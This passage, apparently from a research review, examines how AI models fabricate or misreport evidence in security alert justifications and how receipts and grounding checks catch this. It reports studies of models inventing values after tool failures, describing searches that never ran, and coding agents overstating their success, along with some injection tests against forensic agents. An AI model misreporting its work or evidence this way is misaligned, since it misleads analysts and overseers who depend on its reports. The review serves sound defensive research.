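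*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) comes closer to showing invention. The models it tested had to explain cloud failures from incident reports with little other evidence, and they sometimes made up plausible causes. In one case, a model attributed a failed file upload to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database", when the real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. Based on a reading of the models' answers, *CloudIR-Bench* links such errors to the sparse reports.

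A gap in the logs can be evidence. Wang and colleagues describe agents that treated the lack of logs from a failed component as a lack of evidence, even though the missing logs were a sign of the failure. An attacker who switches off logging on a machine leaves the same kind of gap in the logs a SOC monitors.

### Search results that arrive cut or summarised

A search can run correctly and still return something the model can't use. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance, forced it to call a tool, and had the tool return an unusable result. The accounts and values were fictional, so the model could not recall them from training. A response counted as dishonest if it stated a value the result could not support, or gave a false reason for withholding one.

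Across 688 questions, 14.1% of the responses were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on whether the tool reported its own failure:

- With an explicit error or timeout, no response was dishonest.
- When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% were.
- With a corrupted value the rate was 23.3%, with an empty result 8.1%, and with text cut off before the value 3.5%.

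This is good experimental evidence that unlabelled gaps lead models to invent details, although another model from the same family did the labelling and a person checked only 30 of the labels. The redaction result matters for security logs because organisations may mask names and addresses in them for privacy.

The low figure for truncated text is only partly reassuring, because in that test the text visibly broke off before the answer. A SIEM query that returns the first five of 286 rows gives the model five complete records, and nothing shows that 281 are missing unless the software adds a note. The workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues built limits each database query to five rows.

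Summaries add another step at which evidence can change. In the same workflow, the prompt that produces the verdict contains the summary but not the records. In the worked example, the summary said with 0.5 confidence that someone was scanning the server. The verdict repeated this in almost the same words but raised the confidence to 0.7, with no new records. The summary also listed 127.0.0.1 as a sign of compromise, but every computer uses that address for itself, so it does not identify an outside attacker.

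Later steps may not catch an error in a summary. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) planted a false code in the input of Claude Opus 5 during an artificial assignment task. The model used the code in 60 of 60 trials when it appeared as ordinary text and in 57 of 60 when it appeared as a tool result. In an earlier, smaller test, the model still used the code in 15 of 24 trials when the tool result was labeled as unchecked. A misquoted log field may well pass from a summary into a verdict in the same way, but the experiment did not use security logs.

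### Fields with no honest answer

Many systems require a model to fill in fixed fields, such as "evidence" or "root cause". If the search found nothing and the format has no way to record that, the model is most likely to fill the field with text that resembles evidence.

Sethi and colleagues tested a remedy for this. When they added an instruction to write a line saying whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, the dishonest share fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. It fell only to 6.54% when they instead added an instruction to check the result without naming a failure state. The successful remedy was itself a required field, so required fields can work, but they need a value that the model can honestly enter when it has found nothing.

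Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. None of the prompts specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

Riddell and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they required models to give three ranked explanations for every fault. The second and third explanations were often weakly supported. The researchers observed this by reading the transcripts and did not test a version that allowed fewer explanations. By the same reasoning, if a triage form requires three pieces of evidence for a benign verdict, models will tend to supply three, whatever the logs contain.

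### Reports of searches that never ran

A model can also describe the result of a search that never ran. Gurram found this in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, though two of the 13 models never did it. The main cause was a flaw in the surrounding software. In 462 of 469 runs without a tool call by commercial models, the model wrote its request in the same response as a final answer based on the result it predicted. The software checked for a final answer first, so it ended the run before carrying out the request.

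The software should have stopped the model as soon as it finished the request. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with this software, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. Gurram's rates therefore depend on the software as well as the model, and most of the models are now old.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) identifies four conversations from ordinary use in which a chatbot presented invented output as the result of running code.

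A model with better software can still invent evidence if it does not search. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) gave two models a tool that could settle each question and told them not to guess. Qwen3-32B still made an unsupported claim in 33 of 512 responses, while Gemma 4 called the tool every time and made none.

### Verdicts reached early

Whatever a model has already written becomes part of the input for its next token. If it writes "this looks like routine finance activity" after the first search, that sentence is part of the input when it describes the second search's results. A description that agrees with the sentence may be more likely than one that contradicts it.

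Riddell and colleagues looked for signs of this in 3,073 transcripts, using GPT-5 to label 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Two of these were fixing on an explanation too soon and keeping a claim after later evidence contradicted it. When either was present, correct diagnoses were at least 15 percentage points less common. This association doesn't show that the failures caused the wrong diagnoses, because a difficult case could cause both.

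Wang and colleagues found that agents also stop investigating early when their diagnosis is right. They examined 100 investigations that had reached the correct diagnosis without all the evidence for it. In 73 of them, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In a separate example, an agent blamed slow responses on a deliberate delay in a program's code without ever opening the code, which did contain a three-second pause.

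The order of the output may also matter. In Eilertsen and colleagues' example, the model writes "malicious" and a confidence of 0.9 before its reasons, so the verdict is already in its context when it writes them. An early verdict may make a model misreport a particular field, such as by writing "blocked" instead of "allowed", but this is an inference. A direct test would give a model the same records after a benign verdict and after a malicious one, and compare how it reports each field.

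## How often it happens and how it is counted

Published rates of false evidence in security and forensic reports range from zero to more than 80%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they compared it with.

### Three rates for one justification

Three rates are useful in triage:

- The citation error rate is the number of citations that lead to no record, divided by all citations.
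- The claim error rate is the number of unsupported claims, divided by all checkable claims.
- The report error rate is the number of justifications with at least one such error, divided by all justifications.

Researchers usually count a claim as unsupported if its evidence is fabricated, misquoted, or genuine but too weak. "Unsupported" therefore covers more here than failures of the support condition.

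Of the five items the FIN-07 justification cites, only R9 does not exist, so its citation error rate is 20%. Its claim error rate is 100%, because each of the five grounds fails in some way. If the SOC's other 99 justifications that week were sound, the report error rate would be 1%. A vendor could accurately quote any of these three figures.

Verdict accuracy measures none of these, because it compares only the verdict with the right answer. Tsegai and colleagues, for example, scored agents on whether they dismissed or escalated 1,247 alerts, of which 1,022 were benign. An agent that dismissed all 1,247, citing an invented Microsoft signature each time, would get 82% of the verdicts right, but its citation and report error rates would both be 100%.

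### Deciding what to count

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a paper on checking AI agents that work in finance, gives a general formula for the share of supported claims. Let C be the checkable claims in an output, E the stored evidence, and g the rule for deciding whether the evidence supports a claim. Then:

F = (number of claims c in C for which g(c, E) = supported) / (number of claims in C)

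The paper calls this "a target, not a validated grader", because most of it is still undefined. Someone must decide how to split a text into claims, how far a number may differ from the record, when several records jointly support a claim, and how to treat claims that nobody can settle. A crude rule gives misleading scores. For example, software that only matches names and numbers will accept a claim that an account exceeded its limit even when the balance was below the limit. An output with no checkable claims also shouldn't get a perfect score.

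The choice of denominator can change an error rate a lot. When Das and colleagues tested models on a phone with no reportable findings, they labelled 39 of the models' 65 claims unsupported or contradicted. They calculated an error rate of 81% by excluding 17 of the 65 claims. With those claims included, the rate would be 60%. On their other phone, the rate was 23% (128 of 547 claims).

Some papers define "hallucination rate" differently. *BEACON* (2025), which describes a model that labels cybercrime cases, defines a hallucination as a predicted label absent from the correct answer. The model's rate fell from about 36% to 14% after further training. This is a useful improvement in labelling, but a model could choose every label correctly and still invent the records it cited.

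### The DeepFaith experiment

*DeepFaith* measures the claim error rate in reports on attacks that unfold in several stages. These reports are longer than most triage justifications, but they serve a similar purpose. The system builds on two earlier ones by the same researchers and works as follows:

1. Software turns logs from computers and the network into a graph of programs, files and connections.
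2. One model estimates which stage the attack has reached, and another chooses a defensive action, such as isolating a machine.
3. An explanation module picks out the important part of the graph, the key times and the reason for the action.
4. DeepFaith turns these outputs into text fields, and a language model called LLaMA-2-13B writes a report from them.
5. A checker splits the report into claims and looks for each one among the facts from the earlier models. If fewer than 80% of the claims match, the model writes the report again.

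The faithfulness score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. The researchers ran simulated attacks on a test network with four zones while ordinary activity continued, and averaged the results over 10 runs.

The study compared DeepFaith with three other ways to write the report. The first filled a fixed template from the same evidence. The second gave LLaMA-2-13B the explanation module's output without the organised fields or the instruction to stay within the evidence. The third did the same but also asked the model to reason step by step before writing. The column for invented events comes from a separate analysis of 200 reports.

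| Method | Faithfulness | Unsupported claims | Invented events | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.68 | 0.32 | 21.4% | 180 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.75 | 0.25 | 15.8% | 200 |
| Template | 0.72 | 0.28 | 5.2% | 120 |
| DeepFaith | 0.92 | 0.08 | 6.1% | 130 |

Compared with the plain model, DeepFaith cut the share of unsupported claims from about one in three to one in twelve. Faithfulness is 1 minus that share, so its improvement is the same result. The share of reported events whose times matched the evidence also rose, from 0.60 to 0.88.

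The system uses the same score to reject weak reports and to measure the reports it keeps, which could inflate the result. The effect seems modest, though, because faithfulness was still 0.86 without the checking and rewriting step. Most of the gain therefore came from the organised evidence and the instructions.

The template's score is harder to explain, because 28% of its claims counted as unsupported even though a template that copies its contents from the evidence should produce almost none. The template also left out important evidence at a rate of 22.5%, but omissions should not lower a score that counts only the claims in the report. Perhaps the checker rejected sound claims because of their wording. *DeepFaith* does not compare the checker's decisions with human judgements, so it's hard to know how far to trust the scores.

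The more serious problem for triage is that the "evidence" is the output of the detection and explanation models, not the raw logs, so a report can score 1.0 and still misstate the logs. In the paper's worked example, the upstream model gives a probability of 0.78 that the attacker is moving from one machine to another. A report that names this attack stage counts as faithful even if the model is wrong. Similarly, if an upstream model had recorded the FIN-07 connection as blocked, a report with the word "blocked" would score as supported, and one with the correct word, "allowed", would not.

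LLaMA-2-13B dates from 2023, so the 8% figure is a poor guide to current models. Four smaller models tested in the same system scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for faithfulness.

### From claims to whole reports

An error rate of 8% sounds low, but an analyst relies on a whole justification. Suppose a justification contains n claims, each of which is unsupported with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that every claim is supported is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one unsupported claim is:

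1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim has an 8% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a ten-claim report has about a 57% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.92¹⁰).

| Claim error rate | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 8% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 32% | 85% | 98% | over 99% |

To keep the report error rate below 5% with ten claims per report, a SOC would need a claim error rate of about 0.5%, or one claim in 200.

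The share of reports containing an error depends on how the errors are distributed. If 100 reports make ten claims each and 80 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported, the claim error rate is 8%. If all 80 unsupported claims are in eight reports, only 8% of reports contain an error. If no report has more than one, 80% of reports contain an error.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose searches go badly for 20 of the 100 alerts, and the model gets 32% of its claims wrong in the reports on those alerts but only 2% in the others. The average error rate is still 8%, but about 34% of reports would contain at least one error, instead of 57%.

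Under DeepFaith's threshold, a ten-claim report passes only if it has no more than two unsupported claims. If 100 such reports all passed and 80 of their 1,000 claims (8%) were unsupported, between 40 and 80 of the reports would contain an error.

Errors probably cluster. The same three models had error rates of 23% and 81% on the two phones that Das and colleagues tested. Sethi and colleagues found that the rate of dishonest answers depended heavily on how the tool failed. A model may therefore be reliable on most alerts and very unreliable on those where its searches fail. The calculation that assumes independent errors would then overstate how many reports are affected, but the affected reports would contain more false claims. Those claims may also agree with each other, as the FIN-07 grounds do, which makes the verdict look better supported.

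Counting reports directly requires no assumption about independence. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this for AI coding agents in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared each of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents with the records of the work that preceded it. In 162 reports, or 37%, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established.

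Coding agents mostly report on their own work, while an alert justification mostly describes what other people and programs did, so the 37% is not an estimate for triage. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims from cases in which an agent admitted a reporting error after a user challenged it, and 69% of them overstated the agent's success, for example by announcing a repair that did not work. Still, the study shows that errors of this kind are common in ordinary use and that researchers can count them if the records survive.

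### What other security studies checked

Most studies of models in security investigations scored something other than citations. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about malware infections and gave them summaries of the relevant logs. In *Enhancing Network and Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Saha (2026) had models turn groups of related alerts into incident reports. The table compares these with two studies from earlier sections.

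| Study | Models | Sample | What the researchers scored | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* | Five, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 scenarios | Verdicts, findings and explanations | Correct labels and descriptions of the attacks |
| Banstola and colleagues | gpt-oss | 8 real tickets | Handling time | The same tickets handled manually |
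| Cadet and colleagues | Eight, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 | 17 infections and one staged attack | Answers and attack steps | Published solutions and a timeline made from logs |
| Saha | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 reports on 6 incidents | Invented or contradictory details | The structured summary given to the model |

None of these studies produced a citation error rate by comparing justifications with the raw logs.

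The attack-investigation benchmark came closest to judging the quality of justifications. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each explanation with a description of the attack and scored it from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 3.79 for alert triage to 4.64 for finding movement between machines. Two researchers also rated 30 of the explanations, and Gemini's scores were within one point of theirs 93% of the time.

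That agreement is fairly reassuring about the general quality of the explanations, but the scores can't be converted into an error rate. An explanation that described the attack well but invented one process number might still get a 4. The scores also cover only attacks that the models caught, so they don't measure the quality of justifications for closing an alert. The researchers checked the models' reasoning against the logs for 19 shared false alarms, but they didn't report how many citations were false.

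The university SOC's agent recorded every tool call and was prompted to include raw log data and tool outputs in each report. Banstola and colleagues measured time and did not check the agent's citations, although they could have done so with these records.

Cadet and colleagues asked models to list the files that supported each answer. On questions with several correct items, Claude Sonnet 4 cited two or more files in 95% of its answers and GPT-5.2 in 33%. The researchers counted the cited files but did not test whether the files supported the answers.

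The main scores compared the answers with published solutions. In one case, GPT-5.2 named five outside addresses as possible command-and-control servers. All five were in the logs, but only one was in the solution, and two belonged to Microsoft services. Under *BEACON*'s definition, the other four would be hallucinations, although the model had misinterpreted them rather than invented them.

For the staged attack, Cadet and colleagues went through the logs by hand and built a timeline. Every attack step that the models reported corresponded to real malicious activity. This is a good result, but the check did not cover whether each citation led to the right record or whether each value was correct.

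Saha's thesis claims "near-zero hallucinations" on the basis of 12 reports. A manual check found no invented addresses or hostnames, no attack-technique codes that were absent from the input, no unsupported severity ratings, and no recommendations that contradicted the input. However, GPT-4o produced no technique codes to check.

Twelve reports without an error are weak evidence of a low error rate. If 22% of all such reports contained an error, there would still be about a 5% chance that 12 of them would contain none. The reports also cover only six incidents, each written up by both models, so they are not fully independent. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more with the same confidence would take about 300 independent reports without an error.

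The thesis also has *DeepFaith*'s problem, in a more extreme form. The manual check compared the reports with a summary that condensed 575 alerts into six incidents. Saha made those incidents by joining network data and computer logs from two unrelated public datasets, which the thesis acknowledges as a limitation. A report could match its input perfectly and still connect unrelated events.

The clearest measurement of invented values comes from a test on computer code. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether five models could extract IP addresses from disguised or encrypted code, and counted the addresses they made up. The rate of made-up addresses was 4.8% for Gemini, under 0.25% for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, and zero for Grok and Cohere.

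The invented addresses were heavily concentrated in private ranges, which organisations use inside their own networks. The paper suggests that models substitute these addresses when they cannot decode the real one. Private addresses are common in a SOC's logs, so an invented one would not stand out in a justification.

### No published rate from a working SOC

No one has published a rate of false citations in the triage justifications of a working security operations centre (SOC). The available rates come from test networks, public datasets, phones and code. The one trial on real SOC tickets did not count citation errors.

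The flawed incident summaries that *DeepFaith* cites come from *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Results were more promising when analysts and models worked together. The study is good evidence that the problem occurs with real incidents, but the summaries explained investigations to managers, auditors and lawyers rather than justifying the closure of an alert.

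Two other possible sources do not give a rate. Goyal (2025) promises benchmarks and mentions "hallucinated attack paths" in the abstract for *From Hallucinations to Reality*, a conference session on alert investigation tools, but gives no figures. Goyal, whom the programme lists as a founder, was also presenting an alternative to these tools. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts from security forums on Reddit and noted that little empirical research exists on how practitioners use such tools. Forum posts can show what analysts complain about, but they cannot give a rate because nobody knows how many sound justifications there were for each complaint.

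The missing figure matters because these systems handle so many alerts. Google's agent has handled 5 million. If 1% of its justifications for them contained false evidence, that would be 50,000 justifications, but the true share could be much lower or higher.

A SOC that keeps its justifications and search results could measure its own rate of fabricated and misquoted evidence by checking every claim in a random sample of closed alerts against the stored records. The sample has to be random because analysts mostly reopen alerts where somebody has already noticed a problem.

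## Checking that a cited record exists and is reported correctly

A SOC that keeps its search results can have software compare each justification with them before an analyst reads it. This is a grounding check. The simplest kind tests only whether the cited evidence exists and whether the justification reports it correctly. Ordinary code can do most of the work:

1. Split the justification into claims that each state one thing.
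2. Look up each claim's label in the list that connects labels to records. If the label is not on the list, return "not found".
3. Fetch the record. If the record or the field is missing, return "not found".
4. Convert the reported value and the stored value to the same format and time zone.
5. Compare them, and return "pass" if they match or "mismatch" if they differ.

Splitting free text into separate claims is the least reliable step. "The firewall blocked 203.0.113.45, so the user downloaded nothing" contains an address, an action and an inference, and software has to separate them before it can look anything up. A developer can avoid most of this splitting by making the model submit each claim as a record, a field and a value (R2, action, "blocked"), along with the sentence for the analyst. The sentence may still contain claims that are not in the fields, so it is safer to print values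 from the records than from the model's text.

### The check on FIN-07

The five grounds for the benign verdict on FIN-07 give these results:

| Label | Claim | Reported value | Stored value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Word starting PowerShell is normal for finance staff | Word starts PowerShell | Word starts PowerShell | Pass |
| R2 | R2 shows a blocked connection | Blocked | Allowed | Mismatch |
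| R4 | The file is known to be clean | Clean | No record | Mismatch, if the stored result is a typed value |
| R5 | Nothing installed itself to survive a restart | Zero rows | Zero rows | Pass |
| R9 | update.dll carries a Microsoft signature | Signed by Microsoft | (there is no R9) | Not found |

Whether the check catches the error in R4 depends on how the software stored the lookup result. If it stored only a sentence such as "No threats found for this hash", a check that allows for paraphrase could accept "clean". If it stored a typed value from a fixed set, such as "no record", "harmless" and "malicious", the check would catch the error because "clean" matches only "harmless".

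R1 passes because the record exists and shows Word starting PowerShell. The check can't test the important part of the sentence, about what is normal for finance staff, because there is no field to compare it with. R5 passes because the search returned zero rows. The check never reads R3, because the justification doesn't cite it. An analyst would see two grounds marked "pass", neither of which is a good reason to close the alert.

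### Formats and near misses

The page for *witness* on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes a free forensics tool that works much like this. An agent submits a claim with the records, fields and values it is based on. A short program then re-reads each record and compares the values, without using a language model. If any check fails, the tool rejects the claim and saves the reason.

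The developer tried the tool on data from two Windows machines, one clean and one compromised. It rejected a claim that gave a parent process number as 1233 when the record had 1332. It also rejected a claim that the compromised machine had contacted 185.220.101.5, because no network record contained that address. A claim that "this host is compromised" failed because it cited no fields.

A check that compares times as text can reject a correct one. If an office is an hour ahead of UTC, the world's reference time, and the SIEM stores all times in UTC, it records a connection made at 09:14:05 local time as 08:14:05. The checking software therefore needs the time zone of each log source. If the time zone is missing, the software should leave the claim unresolved instead of assuming one.

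Matching too loosely is more dangerous, because it lets false evidence through. An early version of witness converted "007" to 7, so a claim about account 417 could have matched a record about account 00417. It also accepted the number 1 for a field containing "true", because Python treats the two as equal. The developer fixed both problems. The tool now requires an exact match, except that it ignores spaces around a value and accepts differences in capitalization with a note.

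An exact-match check can reject a claim that most analysts would accept. One forensic tool reported a program's name as "subject_srv.ex", because Windows keeps only the first 14 characters in the location the tool read. Witness rejected a claim that gave the name as "subject_srv.exe" because the last letter was an inference. The agent could then resubmit the claim with the shorter name.

If a reputation lookup returns an empty list of tags, witness stores the empty list as a value, which distinguishes a lookup that returned no tags from one that was never run. It can also check a claim that 12 of 70 security products flagged a file, but it does not determine whether 12 is enough to call the file malicious. In the university SOC's investigation, a check like this would have passed the count of 17 out of 95 products but found no field for the word "confirmed".

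The developer tested the tool on 1,083 claims about the two machines. It accepted all 519 supported claims and rejected all 564 unsupported ones. This is good evidence that the comparison works on the 29 classes of error the developer had thought of. But the claims came with their records, fields and values already specified, so the test skipped the difficult step of extracting these from prose.

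Attackers can also choose some of the text in the evidence, such as file names. In 120 tests with hostile input, the developer found that a line break in a file path could add a fake "Findings" heading to the tool's report. The path was genuine, but the report then displayed findings the tool had never checked. The tool now prints such text on a single line with no formatting. A SOC that shows log values inside a justification needs the same protection.

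### Signed receipts

A grounding check needs a trustworthy account of the searches the model ran. A model writing its own account could invent a search there as easily as in the justification, so *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) has the software around the model write a signed receipt for every tool call.

The title contrasts receipts with cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output. Basu rejects such proofs for everyday assistants because they take minutes per query, and because an output can be genuine and still false.

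A receipt contains:

- an ID and the name of the tool
- a hash of the request
- a hash of the raw result
- the number of results, and key facts that the software extracts from them, such as a sender's name
- the time and duration of the call
- a signature

The software calculates the signature with a standard method called HMAC, which combines a text with a secret key to give a fixed-length code:

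signature = HMAC-SHA256(ID | tool name | request hash | result hash | time, secret key)

Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation to check whether the text has changed, but producing the right code without the key is not feasible. The model receives the tool's result and the receipt's ID, but never the key or the full receipt, so it cannot make a valid receipt for a search that didn't run.

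Most fabricated citations would fail before anyone checked the signature, because the software would find no receipt under a made-up ID. The signature instead protects against someone altering receipts after the software has stored them.

The signature formula as printed protects only part of the receipt. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the formula covers neither that number nor the extracted facts. An intruder who could edit the receipts could change a count from 3 to 5, and the signature would still be valid. Signing the whole receipt would fix this. A checker could also recount the results from the raw output, if the SOC has kept it, because the signature protects the hash of that output.

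To match claims to receipts, Basu asks the model to label each claim with its type and the receipt it relies on. The types come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies sources of knowledge. The software then applies a different test to each:

- For a direct report of a tool's output, it checks the signature and compares the count and facts with the receipt.
- For an inference, it checks that the facts behind the inference are in the receipt.
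- For a comparison, it checks that the comparison is valid.
- For a claim from an outside source, it checks that the software fetched that source.
- For an absence claim, which states that a search found nothing, it checks that the number of results is zero.
- For a claim with no evidence, it warns the user.

Claude included the labels in about 92% of its responses, GPT-4 in 88% and models with downloadable weights in 85%. The software treats a response without labels as having no evidence. It can still catch a missing receipt or a wrong count there, but it is worse at telling an inference from an observation.

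On FIN-07, the receipts would expose R9, but they would expose the "blocked" connection only if the developer had included the action field among the facts to extract. The claim based on R5 would pass as an absence claim.

### The receipts benchmark

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 had no errors. Basu made the other 1,200 by inserting six types of error into correct responses, with 200 scenarios per type.

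| Error | Example of the change | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated tool call | A reference to a call that never ran | 94.2% |
| Wrong count | "3 emails" becomes "5 emails" | 87.6% |
| Wrong fact | A different sender or share price | 89.1% |
| Inference worded as fact | "Alice is worried", as if an email stated it | 82.3% |
| False absence claim | "No results found" when there were results | 91.3% |
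| Fabricated source | A web address the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Other methods did much worse. Asking the model twice and flagging any differences caught 45% of the errors, and a trained classifier caught 68%. The receipts added only about 12 milliseconds per response.

Basu explains some of the misses. Inferences worded as facts are hard to catch if the model labels them as tool output. Checking an outside source means fetching the page again, which fails if the site limits requests or has changed the page. Some wrong counts were missed because Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand, which interfered with comparing them to the receipt. Mixed Hindi and English text caused similar problems.

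Language can't explain most of the misses, since the system also missed about 7% of errors in English. The missed tool calls are the most puzzling, because looking up an ID that doesn't exist should always fail, yet the system missed 5.8% of these errors. Basu doesn't explain these misses or the 8.7% of false absence claims that got through. The software may have failed to extract the claim or its ID from the text. That would fit witness's perfect score, since witness received its claims already split into fields, but nobody has tested this explanation.

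The reported detection rates are also slightly inconsistent. The six types are equally common, so the overall rate should be the average of their individual rates, which is 87%, but the paper gives 91%. With 200 scenarios per type, each type's rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, and none is. Averaging over repeated runs could explain this, but Basu doesn't describe any. It's best to treat the rates as approximate.

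These results may also overstate performance in triage. Basu's examples concern emails and share prices, and most of the inserted errors contradict something that a receipt records directly. Basu acknowledges that real models make subtler errors. A misleading paraphrase may not contradict any count or extracted fact.

The system also raised false alarms, flagging 4% of the error-free scenarios. If 10 of a SOC's 1,000 justifications contained an error, a check with Basu's overall rates would flag about nine of those 10, along with about 40 error-free ones.

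### Why a correct guess is not a finding

A receipt ID, like any other citation label, depends on the list that connects it to a record. Yun and colleagues withheld this list in 28 cases where it was needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 26 guesses in those cases, and 22 were still right.

An investigator with the same evidence could not have told the 22 right answers from the four wrong ones, or shown a colleague why any of the right ones was correct. A finding has to follow from evidence that somebody else can check, so without the list, even the right answers were guesses.

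Yun and colleagues therefore scored each answer on whether it agreed with the complete record and, separately, on whether the evidence given to the model supported it. When a question depended on the list and the list was missing, the supported answer was "insufficient evidence". Across all 64 cases, adding the list raised the number of Sonnet's answers that were supported from 26 to 49, but the number that agreed with the complete record rose only from 46 to 49. Scoring only agreement would have hidden most of the benefit of keeping the list.

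Each case also included a question about where a particular value, such as an account number, appeared in the earlier records. Sonnet answered it correctly in all 64 cases without the list, so careless reading doesn't explain the guesses. Sonnet found the records that contained the value and guessed that the agent had cited one of them.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made unsupported claims in 21 of the 28 cases, and 12 of those claims were right. In 11 cases, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer, so a SOC that accepted any answer the two models agreed on would have accepted all 11.

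The researchers also replaced labels such as "in-3" with random strings, in case the familiar labels had encouraged guessing. Luna's unsupported claims fell to 14, but Sonnet still made 26.

Even with the list, each model gave an unsupported answer, or declined when it should have answered, in 15 of the 64 cases. Across all the tests with a list, the most common error was naming an extra record. A plain matching program made no errors in the 64 cases, with or without the list. When the list was missing, it correctly declined to answer the 28 cases that needed it. This is a strong reason to look up the labels with code rather than another model.

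The study covers one simulated bank, and the researchers removed the lists on purpose, so it doesn't show how often working SOCs lose them. The most obvious risk is an export that copies a justification into a ticket without its list.

### Claims that move between investigations

A genuine receipt can also be attached to the wrong claim. Suppose a model investigates FIN-07 on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a software fault attaches Monday's receipts to Tuesday's justification. Every receipt exists and has a valid signature, but none records Tuesday's searches.

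Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, guard against this by tying three things together in each receipt:

- the claim, with a hash of its text and its exact position in the model's answer
- the source, with the document's version and the position, hash and exact words of the cited passage
- the run, with a hash of every recorded step, in order, up to the answer

The software then calculates one hash from all of these parts:

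joint hash = SHA-256(run ‖ claim ‖ position ‖ evidence ‖ settings and versions)

The sign ‖ means joining the parts end to end. To check a receipt, the software rebuilds each part from the stored files and recalculates the hash. If somebody has swapped in a claim, passage or run from elsewhere, the new hash will differ from the stored one.

Hu and colleagues tried ten kinds of substitution, 128 times each, and the software detected 1,275 of the 1,280. The five misses came from five different kinds, including one receipt swapped between runs. Hu and colleagues don't explain the misses. Changing any hashed part should change the hash, so the fault may lie in the code that rebuilds the parts or in the test itself.

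A simpler solution is to store citations and logs separately and give both the same run ID. This caught 95% of the receipts swapped between runs, so it would probably be enough for the mix-up between Monday and Tuesday. But it caught only 23% of the cases in which a different claim replaced the original, because the run ID stays the same when a claim moves within an investigation. The joint hash caught 99% of these. Checking a receipt took about half a millisecond.

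The method depends on the software that records the steps. The hash shows whether anyone has changed the log since the model answered, but not whether the log was originally accurate. Basu's receipts have the same limit. If a compromised SIEM returned false results, the receipts for them would still be valid.

A valid receipt is also very weak evidence that the claim is true. Hu and colleagues had people label whether the passage supported the claim in 384 claim-passage pairs. Accepting every claim with a valid receipt would have meant accepting 94% of the unsupported ones.

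They also tested a way to compare values in ordinary sentences. The first rule accepted a claim if it shared at least half its words with the passage or appeared in it word for word. This rule accepted 32% of the unsupported claims and 89% of the supported ones. A stricter rule also required every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage, and rejected claims that swapped certain opposites, such as "before" and "after". It accepted 7% of the unsupported claims and 85% of the supported ones.

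The researchers listed 23 pairs of opposites, most of them colours, but did not include "blocked" and "allowed". The stricter rule would probably accept "FIN-07's connection to 203.0.113.45 was blocked" when the record has "allowed", because the host and address match. A SOC could easily add that pair, but comparing the action field directly is safer than trying to list every opposite.

### The Find Evil! contest

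In 2026 the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, ran a contest for AI agents that investigate compromised computers without human help. These investigations are longer than alert triage, but the agents cite the same kinds of evidence. According to the SANS Institute's *Find Evil!*, entrants built on Protocol SIFT, a prototype that connects an AI agent to more than 200 investigation tools.

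False evidence was one of the reasons for the contest. The call for entries, reproduced in Mentra Talent Events' *FIND EVIL!*, says the prototype "hallucinates more than we'd like". In *find-evil*, vinayvobbili, an entrant who later wrote witness, blames the way the prototype skims tool outputs of 50,000 lines.

The contest ran from 15 April to 15 June. Its rules required agents to trace every finding to a specific artefact, such as a file, a position within a file or a log entry. Entrants also had to submit a report on their agent's accuracy, including its hallucinated claims, and logs that let a judge trace any finding to the tool run that produced it.

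SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* describes three rounds of judging. In the first, judges ran the agents on real case data. In the second, they attacked the safeguards, for example by trying to make an agent alter the evidence. In the final round, they ran the finalists' agents on evidence the teams had never seen and traced findings back to the raw data. Judges did not count claims they could not reproduce.

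SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (27 August 2026) reports that 291 teams submitted working code and 123 reached the judging. Ninety incident responders carried out 1,775 evaluations. This is a far more demanding test than most such tools get, particularly because the judges ran the agents themselves.

The winner was Mulder, which Caleb Evans built. The agent has no general command line and can act only through a fixed set of tools. The software logs each tool call under an ID. Each finding the agent submits must cite IDs from that log, and the software rejects the finding if any of them doesn't exist. According to PyPI's *mulder*, this makes it "structurally impossible" to submit a finding with fabricated citations. The software also removes timestamps that appear to be invented.

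The other winners put their rules into code in different ways:

- TRUDI, in second place, runs more than 15 checks on the server, outside the model's control. In one test, the judges gave it a briefing with planted clues. It ran a tool to look for them, found nothing and rejected the briefing.
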